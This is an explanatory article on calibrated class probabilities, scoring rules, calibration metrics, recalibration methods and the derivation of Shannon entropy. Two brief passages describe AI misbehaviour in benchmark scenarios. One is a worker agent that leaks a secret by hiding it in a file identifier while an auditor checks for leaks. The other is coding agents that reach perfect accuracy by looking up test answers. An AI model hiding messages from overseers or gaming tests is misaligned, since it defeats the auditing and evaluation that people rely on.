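# Calibrated class probabilities and Shannon entropy as a measure of predictive uncertainty

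## Class probabilities, log loss and the data that test them

A probabilistic classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a medical record, and reports a probability for every label on a fixed list, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Shannon entropy, a formula from information theory, summarizes them in one number, which is zero when one label has all the probability and largest when all labels are equally probable. Researchers and engineers commonly read that number as the classifier's uncertainty about the input. But entropy is computed only from the reported probabilities, which may be wrong. A classifier is calibrated when its probabilities match how often the labels occur. How informative an entropy value is therefore depends on calibration, and also on whether one number is enough for the user's purpose.

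### From raw scores to probabilities

In *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*, Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in Kenya and Tanzania. One difficulty they mention is that people can mistake a Grant's gazelle for another antelope, such as an impala. Suppose a classifier with just three labels (Grant's gazelle, impala and dik-dik, a much smaller antelope) is given a blurred photograph that could show either of the first two.

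The last layer of a neural network computes one raw score per label, which can be any number, positive or negative. Engineers call these scores logits. The softmax function raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the score for label k. If the scores for the photograph are 1.95, 0.69 and 0, the exponentials are 7.03, 1.99 and 1, their total is 10.02, and the predictive distribution p(x) is (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all three changes nothing. Raising one label's score by 1 relative to another's multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by e.

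Bridle (1989), in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, modified a network's output layer to give mathematically correct probability distributions, and replaced squared error, then the usual training criterion, with a score based on probability. "Correct" here means only that the numbers are non-negative and sum to 1. The network's outputs would meet these conditions even with random weights, so meeting them is no evidence that a predicted probability of 0.70 is right.

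The right figures are the true class probabilities q(x), the probability of each label given everything in the input x. Suppose that, of all the photographs this camera could take with these same pixels, half show a Grant's gazelle, 40% an impala and 10% a dik-dik. Then q(x) = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and the reported 0.70 is too high. The animal belonged to one species, but the pixels don't determine which. A sharper photograph of the same animal would have a different q(x).

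*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows this dependence on the input exactly, using artificial worlds whose rules are known, so that q(x) can be computed for every case. In one world, an auditor checks whether an AI worker has leaked a secret letter by writing it at a certain position in a 16-letter file identifier. Half of the workers do so, and the others leave the identifier random. The auditor knows only that the secret is one of m letters. A leaker's identifier always has one of those m letters at that position, and an innocent worker's has one with probability m/26, so when the auditor finds such a letter, the probability of a leak is 26/(26 + m). For the same worker, that probability is 0.96 if the auditor knows the secret exactly, 0.87 if it could be any of four letters and 0.76 if it could be any of eight.

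### Why one label does not reveal q(x)

Outside such simulations, a test set usually has one label per input. If an expert identifies the animal in the blurred photograph as an impala, that label rules out only the distributions that give impala a probability of zero. The true probability could still be 0.05, 0.4 or 0.99. Nobody can repeat the trial, because the next photograph will have different pixels and its own q(x).

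More data of the same kind do not remove the problem. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, describe two worlds. In one, every day has a probability of rain of 1/2. In the other, a random choice before the start of time gave half the days a probability of 1 and the rest 0. The rain records of the two worlds look alike, however long they run.

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied problems with two labels, coded 0 and 1, in which no input ever occurs twice. Suppose a method outputs intervals that contain the true probability of label 1 for at least 90% of new inputs, whatever process generates the data. Barber proved that these intervals must also contain the label itself at least 90% of the time, because the method has to allow for the possibility that each input determines its label, even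 when it doesn't. If the true probability is 0.5 for every input, Barber's formula gives an average interval length of at least 0.9, out of a possible 1, however much data is available. Statisticians do obtain narrow intervals by assuming that similar inputs have similar probabilities, but the reliability of those intervals depends on that assumption.

Another way to avoid relying on a single label is to ask many people about the same input. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 judgments on 10,000 small, low-resolution images, about 51 per image. For one such image, which Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, the votes are split among cat, dog and bird. Vote shares directly estimate q(x) if the label means "what a randomly chosen person would answer".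 For the antelope, the label means the species, and a dozen volunteers can agree on the wrong one, so Hockerts and colleagues used an expert's identification as the test label and the volunteers' votes to measure how hard each image was. Vote shares are also subject to sampling error. A share near one half has a standard error of about 7 percentage points with 51 votes and 14 with 12.

Single labels do reveal averages. Suppose 1,000 photographs all received the distribution (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), with 0.70 for gazelle. If 0.70 is right for the group, the number of gazelles will lie between about 670 and 730 about 95% of the time. A count of 500 would therefore refute the prediction for the group, even though nobody knows q(x) for any one photograph. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) quotes a similar explanation that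 Britain's Met Office used to give the public. An 80% forecast of rain is tested by whether rain fell on about 80% of "a long run of days" with that forecast, so one dry day does not make it wrong.

Some philosophers of probability would judge forecasts only by outcomes, without needing to suppose that "true probabilities" exist. *On Individual Risk* (2014) takes this view. One can accept it as an account of testing and still use q(x) to define an ideal prediction, as the theory of losses does.

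### Scoring a predictive distribution

A loss assigns a penalty to a prediction once the label is known. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the label that occurred. The Brier score is the sum, over all labels, of the squared difference between the label's predicted probability and its outcome, which is 1 for the label that occurred and 0 for the others. Zero-one loss is 0 if the label with the highest predicted probability is correct and 1 if it is wrong, so its average over a test set is the error rate.

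If the photograph with p(x) = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) turns out to show an impala, the log loss is −ln 0.20 = 1.609. The Brier score is 0.70² + (0.20 − 1)² + 0.10² = 1.14. The three possible outcomes give these penalties:

| Label that occurs | Log loss (nats) | Brier score | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant's gazelle | 0.357 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Impala | 1.609 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Dik-dik | 2.303 | 1.34 | 1 |

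The Brier score in this form runs from 0 to 2, as in Brier's original definition. Many authors halve it, and the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) divide it by the number of classes, so scores from different papers are not always comparable. Log loss has no upper limit, and a single input whose label received probability zero makes the average infinite.

The expected loss weights each penalty by the true probability of the outcome. With q(x) = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the expected log loss of the prediction is 0.5 × 0.357 + 0.4 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 1.052. Two other predictions for the same photograph, one equal to q(x) and one far too extreme, show how the losses differ:

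| Reported distribution | Expected log loss (nats) | Expected Brier score | Expected zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) | 0.943 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 1.052 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 2.313 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

A loss is proper if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected value, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Log loss and the Brier score are strictly proper. Zero-one loss is proper but not strictly proper, because any report that gives the gazelle the highest probability does as well as the true probabilities. Selecting models by accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer 0.50 to 0.98. Sources use different terms for the same mathematics. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) calls zero-one loss proper but not strictly proper, whereas Valdenegro-Toro reserves "proper" for the strict case and lists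 accuracy as improper.

Log loss is strictly proper even though it ignores the probabilities of all the labels that did not occur. Silva Filho and colleagues discuss this using the predictions (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). If the first label occurs, both have a loss of −ln 0.8 = 0.223, but their average losses differ over many inputs. Where the true probabilities are (0.8, 0.2, 0), the second label occurs a fifth of the time, and the loss is then 1.609 for the first prediction and 2.303 for the second. The expected losses are therefore 0.500 and 0.639.

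### KL divergence, the avoidable part of log loss

Subtract the expected log loss of a perfect report from that of the actual report. The result is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(q‖p) = Σ_k q_k log(q_k / p_k)

For the photograph, the KL divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) = −0.168 + 0.277 + 0 = 0.109, which is the gap between 1.052 and 0.943 in the table. Exchanging p and q gives 0.097, so KL divergence is not symmetric and therefore not a distance in the ordinary sense.

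The general proof that expected log loss is lowest at p = q uses the fact that ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = p_k/q_k, multiplying both sides by q_k and summing over the classes with q_k > 0 (the others add nothing to the KL divergence) gives Σ q_k ln(p_k/q_k) ≤ Σ p_k − Σ q_k ≤ 1 − 1 = 0. The left side is minus the KL divergence, so the divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when p_k = q_k for every class. This is Gibbs' inequality. The Brier score needs a simpler argument because its avoidable part is the squared distance between p and q, which here is 0.2² + 0.2² + 0² = 0.08.

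The average log loss over a large test set, with one label per input, estimates the expected log loss, which is lowest when p(x) = q(x) for every input. An experimenter can therefore rank two classifiers without knowing q(x) for any input, although chance variation in the labels can affect the ranking. The ranking does not show how far the better classifier is from the true probabilities. An average of 1.052 could come from poor predictions on an easy problem or perfect predictions on a harder one.

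Dai and colleagues could separate the two because they knew q(x). They measured the KL divergence of two models when predicting whether a journal or conference would accept a submission. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had a mean divergence of 0.199 nats with no labelled examples in its prompt and 0.411 with 50. For Jev, a "decision model" from TypeSafe AI, the mean fell from 0.248 to 0.203. They also let some coding agents see the labels of the test cases, and those agents could reach perfect accuracy, often by looking up the answers. When scored against q(x), the same answers had a lower average accuracy than the visible information allowed.

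### The entropy formula

The Shannon entropy of a predictive distribution is

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

where a class with probability zero contributes zero. Logarithms to base 2 give the result in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats; one nat is about 1.443 bits. For (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) in bits, the sum is 0.70 × 0.515 + 0.20 × 2.322 + 0.10 × 3.322 = 1.157.

| Distribution | Entropy in bits | Entropy in nats |
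|---|---|---|
| Certain: (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Reported: (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 1.157 | 0.802 |
| True: (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) | 1.361 | 0.943 |
| Uniform: (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.585 | 1.099 |

The uniform distribution has the highest entropy, log K for K classes, so the maximum rises with the number of classes, from 1 bit for two to almost 10 bits for a thousand. Hockerts and colleagues computed the entropy of their volunteers' vote shares. Only five images in their Kenyan test set exceeded 1.54 bits, a little less than the entropy of an even split among three species.

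The entropy of the true distribution, 0.943 nats, equals the expected log loss given earlier for a perfect report, because setting p = q in the expected log loss gives the entropy formula. In general, expected log loss is H(q) + KL(q‖p), where the first term is unavoidable and the second is avoidable. Someone who has only the classifier's output cannot compute either term. They can compute H(p), which for the blurred photograph is 0.802 nats. This is lower than the expected log loss of a perfect report (0.943 nats) and well below that of the classifier's actual report (1.052 nats).

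## What it means for predicted probabilities to be calibrated

Calibration is a property of groups of inputs, because a prediction can only be tested on a group. Let c(p) be the observed frequencies of the labels among all inputs that receive the predictive distribution p. Calibration compares p with c(p), and the two can agree even if the true probabilities vary within the group. Definitions of calibration differ in how much of p they check and which inputs they group together.

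### Four definitions

In the table, Y is the label, p_k is the probability reported for class k, and m is the class with the highest reported probability.

| Definition | Inputs in one group | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Full calibration | Same distribution p | P(Y = k given p) = p_k for every class k, or c(p) = p |
| Classwise calibration | Same probability s for class k | P(Y = k given p_k = s) = s |
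| Top-label calibration | Same top class m and same confidence s | P(Y = m given m and s) = s |
| Confidence calibration | Same confidence s, any top class | P(Y = m given s) = s |

Full calibration implies the other three, because each of their groups is a union of smaller groups within which p is the same. If gazelles make up 30% of every smaller group, they make up 30% of the union. Top-label calibration implies confidence calibration for the same reason, but confidence calibration does not imply top-label calibration. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time when it reports "gazelle" with confidence 0.70, and 60% of the time when it reports "impala" with confidence 0.70. If the two cases are equally common, it is right 70% of the time across both, so it satisfies confidence calibration at 0.70 but not top-label calibration.

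Neither top-label nor confidence calibration constrains the probabilities of the classes below the top one. If a model gives each of 1,000 photographs probabilities of 0.70 for gazelle, 0.20 for impala and 0.10 for dik-dik, and the photographs show 700 gazelles, 100 impalas and 200 dik-diks, both conditions hold. Classwise calibration fails, because the impala probability is twice the observed frequency and the dik-dik probability is half of it.

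With only two labels, the probability of one determines the probability of the other, so full, classwise and top-label calibration are equivalent. Silva Filho and colleagues say confidence calibration is equivalent too, but this is true only if inputs with different top labels stay in separate groups.

With three or more labels it is tempting to rank classwise calibration above confidence calibration, since it checks every class. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, calls it the more restrictive of the two. A footnote in the survey by Silva Filho and colleagues has a counterexample. A classifier sees 40 inputs and gives each of four distributions to ten of them:

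| Reported distribution | Class 1 occurs | Class 2 occurs | Class 3 occurs | Top prediction correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 of 10 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 of 10 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0.0) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 of 10 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 2 | 7 | 1 | 7 of 10 |

The classifier gives class 1 probability 0.4 in the second and third rows, where it occurs 3 + 5 = 8 times in 20, and probability 0.3 in the other two, where it occurs 4 + 2 = 6 times in 20. Both probabilities equal the class's frequency in those rows. The same is true of class 2, which has probability 0.3 in the first two rows (6 in 20) and 0.6 in the last two (12 in 20). Class 3 has a different probability in every row, and each equals its frequency in that row. The classifier is therefore classwise calibrated.

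The confidence of 0.6 in the last two rows matches the outcomes, since 12 of the 20 top predictions are correct. The confidence of 0.4 in the first two rows is too high, since only 7 of 20 (35%) are correct. The classwise check on class 1 missed this error because it combined the second row, where 0.4 was too high, with the third, where it was too low. The confidence check leaves out class 1 in the third row, where it is not the top class, so the two errors no longer cancel.

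Predictions can meet every definition of calibration without being informative. For example, a classifier that ignores its input and always reports the overall class proportions is fully calibrated. Inputs that receive the same prediction can also have different true class probabilities, and no calibration check will detect that.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Most classifiers rarely output exactly the same probability twice, so counting outcomes requires grouping similar predictions into bins. Meteorologists have done this for a century. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 in which Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts into ten ranges. Rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, so those forecasts were slightly too low.

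A reliability diagram plots one point per bin, with the average prediction on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. Calibrated predictions lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. When the horizontal axis shows confidence, a point below the diagonal means overconfidence. Some diagrams instead place each point at the centre of its bin, which can move a perfectly calibrated classifier's points off the diagonal by up to half a bin's width.

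Expected calibration error, usually shortened to ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. For confidence calibration the calculation has four steps:

1. For each test input, record the confidence and whether the top prediction was correct.
2. Sort the inputs into bins by confidence.
3. In each bin, take the absolute difference between the average confidence and the fraction correct.
4. Average these gaps, weighting each bin by its number of inputs.

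Silva Filho and colleagues work through an example with 30 inputs and three classes. With five bins of equal width, the lowest is empty, because the top probability can't be below one third:

| Confidence | Inputs | Average confidence | Fraction correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 0.2, up to 0.4 | 7 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Over 0.4, up to 0.6 | 10 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Over 0.6, up to 0.8 | 11 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
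| Over 0.8 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error is (7 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.26 + 11 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.05) / 30 = 0.21. A classwise version repeats the calculation with the probabilities of each class and averages the results. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap (here 0.30), so a bin with one or two inputs can determine it.

### Why the binned number can be too low or too high

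Putting all 30 inputs into a single bin lowers the error from 0.21 to 0.18. The classifier was underconfident in the first and last bins and overconfident in the other two, and these errors partly cancel when the bins are merged. In other cases they cancel completely. For example, a bin might hold 100 inputs with confidence near 0.65, of which 75 are correct, and 100 with confidence near 0.75, of which 65 are correct. The average confidence and the fraction correct are both 0.70, so the gap is zero even though every confidence in the bin is wrong by 0.10.

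Narrower bins reduce this problem but contain fewer inputs, so chance alone can produce a gap between the reported probability and the fraction correct. If every input in a bin has a true probability s of being correct and the classifier reports exactly s, the fraction correct will still usually differ slightly from s. With n inputs in the bin, the average absolute difference is roughly 0.8 × √(s(1 − s)/n). For s = 0.7, that is 0.037 with 100 inputs, 0.012 with 1,000 and 0.004 with 10,000. Step 3 takes absolute values, so the differences in separate bins add up instead of cancelling. A classifier with perfect probabilities near 0.7 and 100 test inputs per bin would score about 0.037, not zero.

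These two biases have opposite signs, and their net effect depends on the number of bins and the size of the test set. Expected calibration errors from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use similar numbers of bins and test sets of similar size. Lane counts 82 major calibration metrics, and about ten new ones have appeared every year since 2017, many of them attempts to deal with this problem.

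### What the estimators of 2026 change

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, do without bins. Their estimator fits a second model, the recalibrator, which sees only the classifier's predictions and learns to correct them. For the ordinary (absolute) calibration error with two labels, coded 0 and 1, the procedure is simple:

1. Split the test set into five parts and fit the recalibrator on four of them.
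2. For each input in the fifth part, ask whether the recalibrator would raise or lower the reported probability.
3. If it would raise it, record the label minus the reported probability. If it would lower it, record the reported probability minus the label.
4. Repeat for the other parts and average everything.

The recorded values average out to the true gap where the recalibrator has the right direction, and to minus the gap where it has the wrong one. A poor recalibrator can therefore only lower the expected estimate, and fitting noise cannot inflate it, because step 3 uses labels that were held out when the recalibrator was trained. On average, the estimate never exceeds the true error. In the bin above, the binned gap was zero, but the estimate will be about 0.10 as long as the recalibrator learns that predictions near 0.65 are too low and those near 0.75 are too high.

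Testing an estimator requires data whose true calibration error is known. To create such data, Berta and colleagues took 344 real classifiers of tabular data (records with columns, such as loan applications), fitted a model of how the labels depended on the predictions, and drew new labels from that model. On two-class problems, most of the estimators that fit and evaluate on the same inputs overestimated the absolute error in 69% to 98% of the trials. Versions of V-ECE did so in 13% to 34%, but they tended to underestimate the error instead. For two classes, the median estimate was 84% of the true value. With more classes it was 72%, and for squared errors only 30%. On the absolute two-class error, V-ECE was about as accurate as an older method, binned ECE with equal numbers of inputs per bin.

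A second proposal, for two labels only, needs neither bins nor a recalibrator. In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) sort the test inputs by predicted probability and compute each input's residual, which is the label (0 or 1) minus the prediction. They then multiply each residual by the next one in the list and average the products. If the predictions are calibrated, the residuals and their products both average zero. If the true frequency exceeds the prediction by 0.10 in some region, two neighbours there each have an average residual of 0.10, and their product averages 0.01, the square of the error. Errors of +0.10 near 0.65 and −0.10 near 0.75 both contribute +0.01, so they do not cancel. Chatterjee and Barber proved that, with at least four test inputs, the expected value of this measure is zero only if the classifier is perfectly calibrated,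 which is not true of binned ECE.

Both methods need assumptions. If the label depended on the fifth decimal place of the prediction, neighbouring predictions would have unrelated labels, and no method that learns from neighbours could distinguish the pattern from noise. Chatterjee and Barber restate a theorem that makes this precise for a classifier whose predictions cover some interval around 0.5. For every estimator and every sample size, there is a data distribution on which the average estimate is wrong by at least 0.125 on the squared scale. Real classifiers are unlikely to be so irregular. If the error changes smoothly with the prediction, the bias of the ranking measure shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of test inputs.

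### Why full calibration is hard to check

All the checks so far examine one probability at a time. Full calibration concerns whole distributions, and with many classes there are so many of these that almost every bin would be empty. Rounding each probability to a multiple of 0.1 still leaves 66 possible distributions for three classes, 92,378 for ten, and about 43 trillion for a hundred.

Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, proved that no cleverer method avoids the problem in general. Consider any test that accepts a fully calibrated classifier with probability at least 2/3 and rejects one whose distance from full calibration is at least α, also with probability at least 2/3. For K classes, with K large enough, such a test needs at least

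(C/α)^((K − 1)/2)

labelled examples, where C is a fixed constant. If C/α were 4, that would be 512 examples for ten classes and about 6 × 10²⁹ for a hundred.

The proof compares two worlds, much like the two histories of rain that Roth and colleagues describe. In both, the classifier reports distributions from a very long list, all far apart and none close to certainty. In the first world, each label is a fresh draw from the reported distribution, so the classifier is fully calibrated. In the second, each distribution on the list has a single label, drawn from it once and repeated every time that distribution occurs. The classifier is then badly miscalibrated, because it reports uncertainty where the label is fixed. The two worlds look identical until some distribution occurs twice. By the birthday paradox, the number of examples needed to see a repeat is roughly the square root of the length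 of the list. That length can be exponential in the number of classes, so the number of examples needed can be too.

Gopalan and colleagues proved that the same bound holds even for a test that ignores such erratic errors and checks only for those that vary smoothly with the prediction. The bound is for the worst case, and a classifier that concentrates its predictions on a few kinds of distribution may be easier to test. Still, the theorem implies that with many classes, a V-ECE near zero means only that the recalibrator detected no miscalibration, although a clearly positive value is evidence of it.

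### What the weaker definitions give up

Classwise and confidence calibration need far fewer data because each deals with one number at a time. Gopalan and colleagues illustrate the cost with a classifier that has separate labels for cats and dogs, and a user who wants to know whether a picture shows either. The natural answer is the sum of the two probabilities. It can be wrong even when each probability is calibrated on its own. Suppose the labels are cat, dog, car and truck, and four distributions are equally common:

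| Reported (cat, dog, car, truck) | Observed frequencies | Reported "cat or dog" | Observed "cat or dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Every class passes the classwise check. When the classifier reports 0.2 for "cat", cats occur 30% of the time in the first row and 10% in the second, which averages 20%. But pictures given 0.5 for "cat or dog" show a cat or a dog less often than pictures given 0.4. This matters for entropy because entropy depends on the whole distribution. Classwise calibration guarantees that each probability is correct only on average over many distributions, and those distributions may have different entropies.

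Gopalan and colleagues propose a compromise, projected smooth calibration, which requires that for every possible set of labels, the sum of the predicted probabilities be close to a calibrated probability. For a fixed tolerance, the computation needed to check this grows as a power of the number of classes rather than exponentially. But the power rises as the tolerance shrinks, so a strict check still takes a lot of computation.

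### Temperature, vector and matrix scaling

Engineers can often correct a miscalibrated classifier's probabilities without retraining it. The usual methods need labelled inputs that were not used in training, and they adjust the raw scores before the softmax function turns them into probabilities.

Temperature scaling divides every score by the same positive number T, called the temperature. The engineer chooses the T that gives the lowest average log loss on the held-out inputs and uses it for all later inputs. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and one below 1 makes it more extreme. The order of the classes stays the same, so the top prediction doesn't change.

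For the blurred photograph, with scores of 1.95 for gazelle, 0.69 for impala and 0 for dik-dik, a temperature of 2 changes the distribution from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.52, 0.28, 0.20). The true probabilities were (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The gazelle's probability is now nearly right, but the dik-dik's has doubled from the correct 0.10 to 0.20. No temperature can shift probability from the gazelle to the impala without also changing the dik-dik's.

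Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier a_k and offset b_k, so that the new score is a_k z_k + b_k. K classes require fitting 2K numbers, again by minimizing log loss. Offsets of −0.34 for the gazelle and 0.70 for the impala, with all multipliers at 1, would change the example's probabilities to almost exactly (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The same offsets apply to every other photograph, so this helps only if the classifier generally gives gazelles too much probability relative to impalas.

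Matrix scaling makes each new score a weighted sum of all the old ones, plus an offset. It could, for example, lower the gazelle's score only when the impala's is also high. This requires fitting K² + K numbers, which is 12 for three classes, 10,100 for a hundred and about a million for a thousand. With a small held-out set, many of them will fit noise. Unlike temperature scaling, vector and matrix scaling can change the top prediction.

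The main alternatives work on one probability at a time. Histogram binning replaces every probability in a bin with the observed frequency of the class in that bin. Isotonic regression also assigns one value to each range of probabilities, but it chooses the ranges from the data and never reverses the order of two predictions. With more than two classes, engineers apply these methods to each class separately and then rescale the results to sum to 1, which can undo part of the calibration.

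### Which method works best

Interest in these methods grew after 2017, when Guo, Pleiss, Sun and Weinberger published *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They found that the deep image classifiers of the time were strongly overconfident, and that temperature scaling corrected most of the overconfidence. For one 110-layer network that sorted small images into 100 classes, temperature scaling reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3%. The paper also introduced vector and matrix scaling, and it made confidence calibration and binned ECE the standard way to report results. Later comparisons used few datasets, different bins and different implementations, and sometimes contradicted one another.

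*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison, with 1,791 experiments that each pair a trained classifier with a dataset. Most use tabular data and 41 use images. Every recalibration method learns from the same held-out predictions and labels, and the benchmark measures how much each method improves the Brier score on test data.

They did not rank methods by expected calibration error (ECE), because a method that replaced every prediction with the overall class proportions would score almost perfectly while discarding all the classifier's information about the input. The Brier score penalizes that loss. A recalibration method uses only the prediction, so it can't add information about the input, and any improvement in the expected Brier score has to come from better calibration. The two criteria can give opposite results. On 832 two-class experiments with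 older tabular models, histogram binning with equal numbers of inputs per bin reduced ECE the most, by 2.4 percentage points, but had the worst average Brier score of the 20 entries, worse than leaving the predictions unchanged.

The next table gives the average improvement in Brier score, multiplied by 100, for tabular problems with three or more classes. The older models include logistic regression and random forests, and the newer ones include foundation models, which come pretrained on many datasets.

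| Method | Fitted numbers for K classes | Older models (520 experiments) | Newer models (84 experiments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 0.41 | −0.02 |
| Vector scaling | 2K | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Matrix scaling | K² + K | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| Structured matrix scaling | K² + K | 0.63 | 0.02 |

Structured matrix scaling has the same form as matrix scaling but penalizes large corrections, with penalties that depend on the number of classes and the number of held-out inputs. The differences within each column are small compared with the uncertainty of the averages, so Berta and colleagues rank methods mainly by win rate, the share of competing methods that a method beats in an experiment. On image problems with several classes, structured matrix scaling had a win rate close to 0.95, while the uncorrected classifiers had win rates below 0.2. Berta and colleagues invented structured matrix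 scaling, but they have published the data and code, so others can check the result.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, fitting a million numbers was too slow. The best method was a variant of temperature scaling that averages the original probabilities, the scaled probabilities and a uniform distribution. Methods that treat each class separately mostly made the predictions worse.

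In *CalArena*, generic machine-learning models such as boosted decision trees usually performed worse than dedicated calibration methods. They may be useful if they start from the output of temperature scaling and learn only the remaining corrections. In the *V-ECE* experiments, trees trained this way recovered more calibration error than structured matrix scaling did. For an engineer with many classes and little held-out data, temperature scaling is still a sensible first choice. With more data, a regularized method that treats classes differently will usually do better.

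### How well calibrated current models are

How miscalibrated a model is depends on what kind of model it is. For the newer tabular models in the table above, the best recalibration method improved the Brier score by only 0.0003, so there was little miscalibration that any of the methods could correct. The older tabular models were also close to calibrated. In the test data for *V-ECE*, half of the two-class classifiers had a true calibration error of 0.012 or less. A binned estimate with 1,000 inputs per bin could show an error of 0.012 by chance alone.

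Image classifiers are more varied, and the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 is no longer a safe assumption. Lane cites work from 2021 which found that newer designs, especially those without convolutions (the small sliding filters of earlier image networks), were among the best calibrated. In *Beyond overconfidence* (2025), Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner found that large pretrained image models tended to be underconfident on images like those they had been trained on. An underconfident classifier has entropy values that are too high and needs a temperature below 1. The low win rate of uncorrected image classifiers in *CalArena* confirms that recalibration is usually worthwhile, but the benchmark mixes recent networks with much older ones, so it does not show how large a current model's error is.

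The evidence is thinner for language models. *CalArena* includes no language models, partly because a model that predicts the next word fragment has so many classes that few recalibration methods can be applied. The best-known measurement comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which gave the model's expected calibration error on a set of multiple-choice exam questions as 0.007 before post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and 0.074 after it. A likely reason for the increase is that the first stage of training minimizes log loss, which is lowest at the true probabilities, whereas post-training mostly optimizes for other goals, such as answers that people prefer. Developers have changed their post-training methods a great deal since then, so the size of this increase is a poor guide to models of 2026. The divergences that Dai and colleagues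 measured for GPT-5.6 Luna are recent, but they combine miscalibration with the model's failure to distinguish inputs whose true probabilities differ.

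## Why Shannon entropy was chosen

Even when a classifier's probabilities are correct, summarizing its uncertainty in a single number requires choosing a formula. Many formulas are zero when one label is certain and largest when all labels are equally probable, including one minus the confidence, which is easier to explain than Shannon's sum of logarithms. Three arguments support Shannon's formula, starting from axioms, code lengths and losses. Their premises differ, so a reader can accept one argument and reject another.

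### Shannon's three requirements

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, proposed the formula in 1948 in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. He wanted to measure how much information a source of messages produces, and he began with a simpler problem. Given only the probabilities of some possible events, how uncertain is the outcome? He required three things of any measure H:

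1. H changes continuously with the probabilities, so a tiny change in them cannot make it jump.
2. When all n outcomes are equally likely, H increases with n.
3. Splitting one choice into successive stages leaves the total unchanged. The total is the H of the first stage plus the H of each later choice, multiplied by the probability of having to make that choice.

Shannon illustrated the staging rule with three outcomes whose probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A single draw could settle the matter. Alternatively, one could toss a fair coin, accept the first outcome on heads, and on tails choose between the other two with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The final probabilities are the same either way, since half of 2/3 is 1/3 and half of 1/3 is 1/6. The rule therefore requires that

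H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + ½ H(2/3, 1/3)

The entropy formula passes this test. In bits, the left side is 1/2 × 1 + 1/3 × 1.585 + 1/6 × 2.585 = 1.459. On the right, the coin toss contributes 1 bit and the second choice contributes half of 0.918, which also makes 1.459.

Shannon proved that the only functions meeting all three requirements have the form −K Σ p_k log p_k, where K is a positive constant that sets the unit.

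### How the requirements force the formula

The proof starts with A(n), the uncertainty of a choice among n equally likely outcomes. A choice among eight is the same as three successive choices between two, so the staging rule gives A(8) = 3A(2), and in general A(s^m) = m A(s). Logarithms have this property. To show that only logarithms do, Shannon compared powers of different numbers. For example, 3^10 (59,049) lies between 2^15 (32,768) and 2^16 (65,536). Because A increases with n, 10A(3) must lie between 15A(2) and 16A(2), so A(3) is between 1.5 and 1.6 times A(2). Using 3^100 instead narrows the range to between 1.58 and 1.59. Higher powers narrow it further, and the only number in every range is the base-2 logarithm of 3, about 1.585. The same argument works for every other pair of numbers, so A(n) = K log n.

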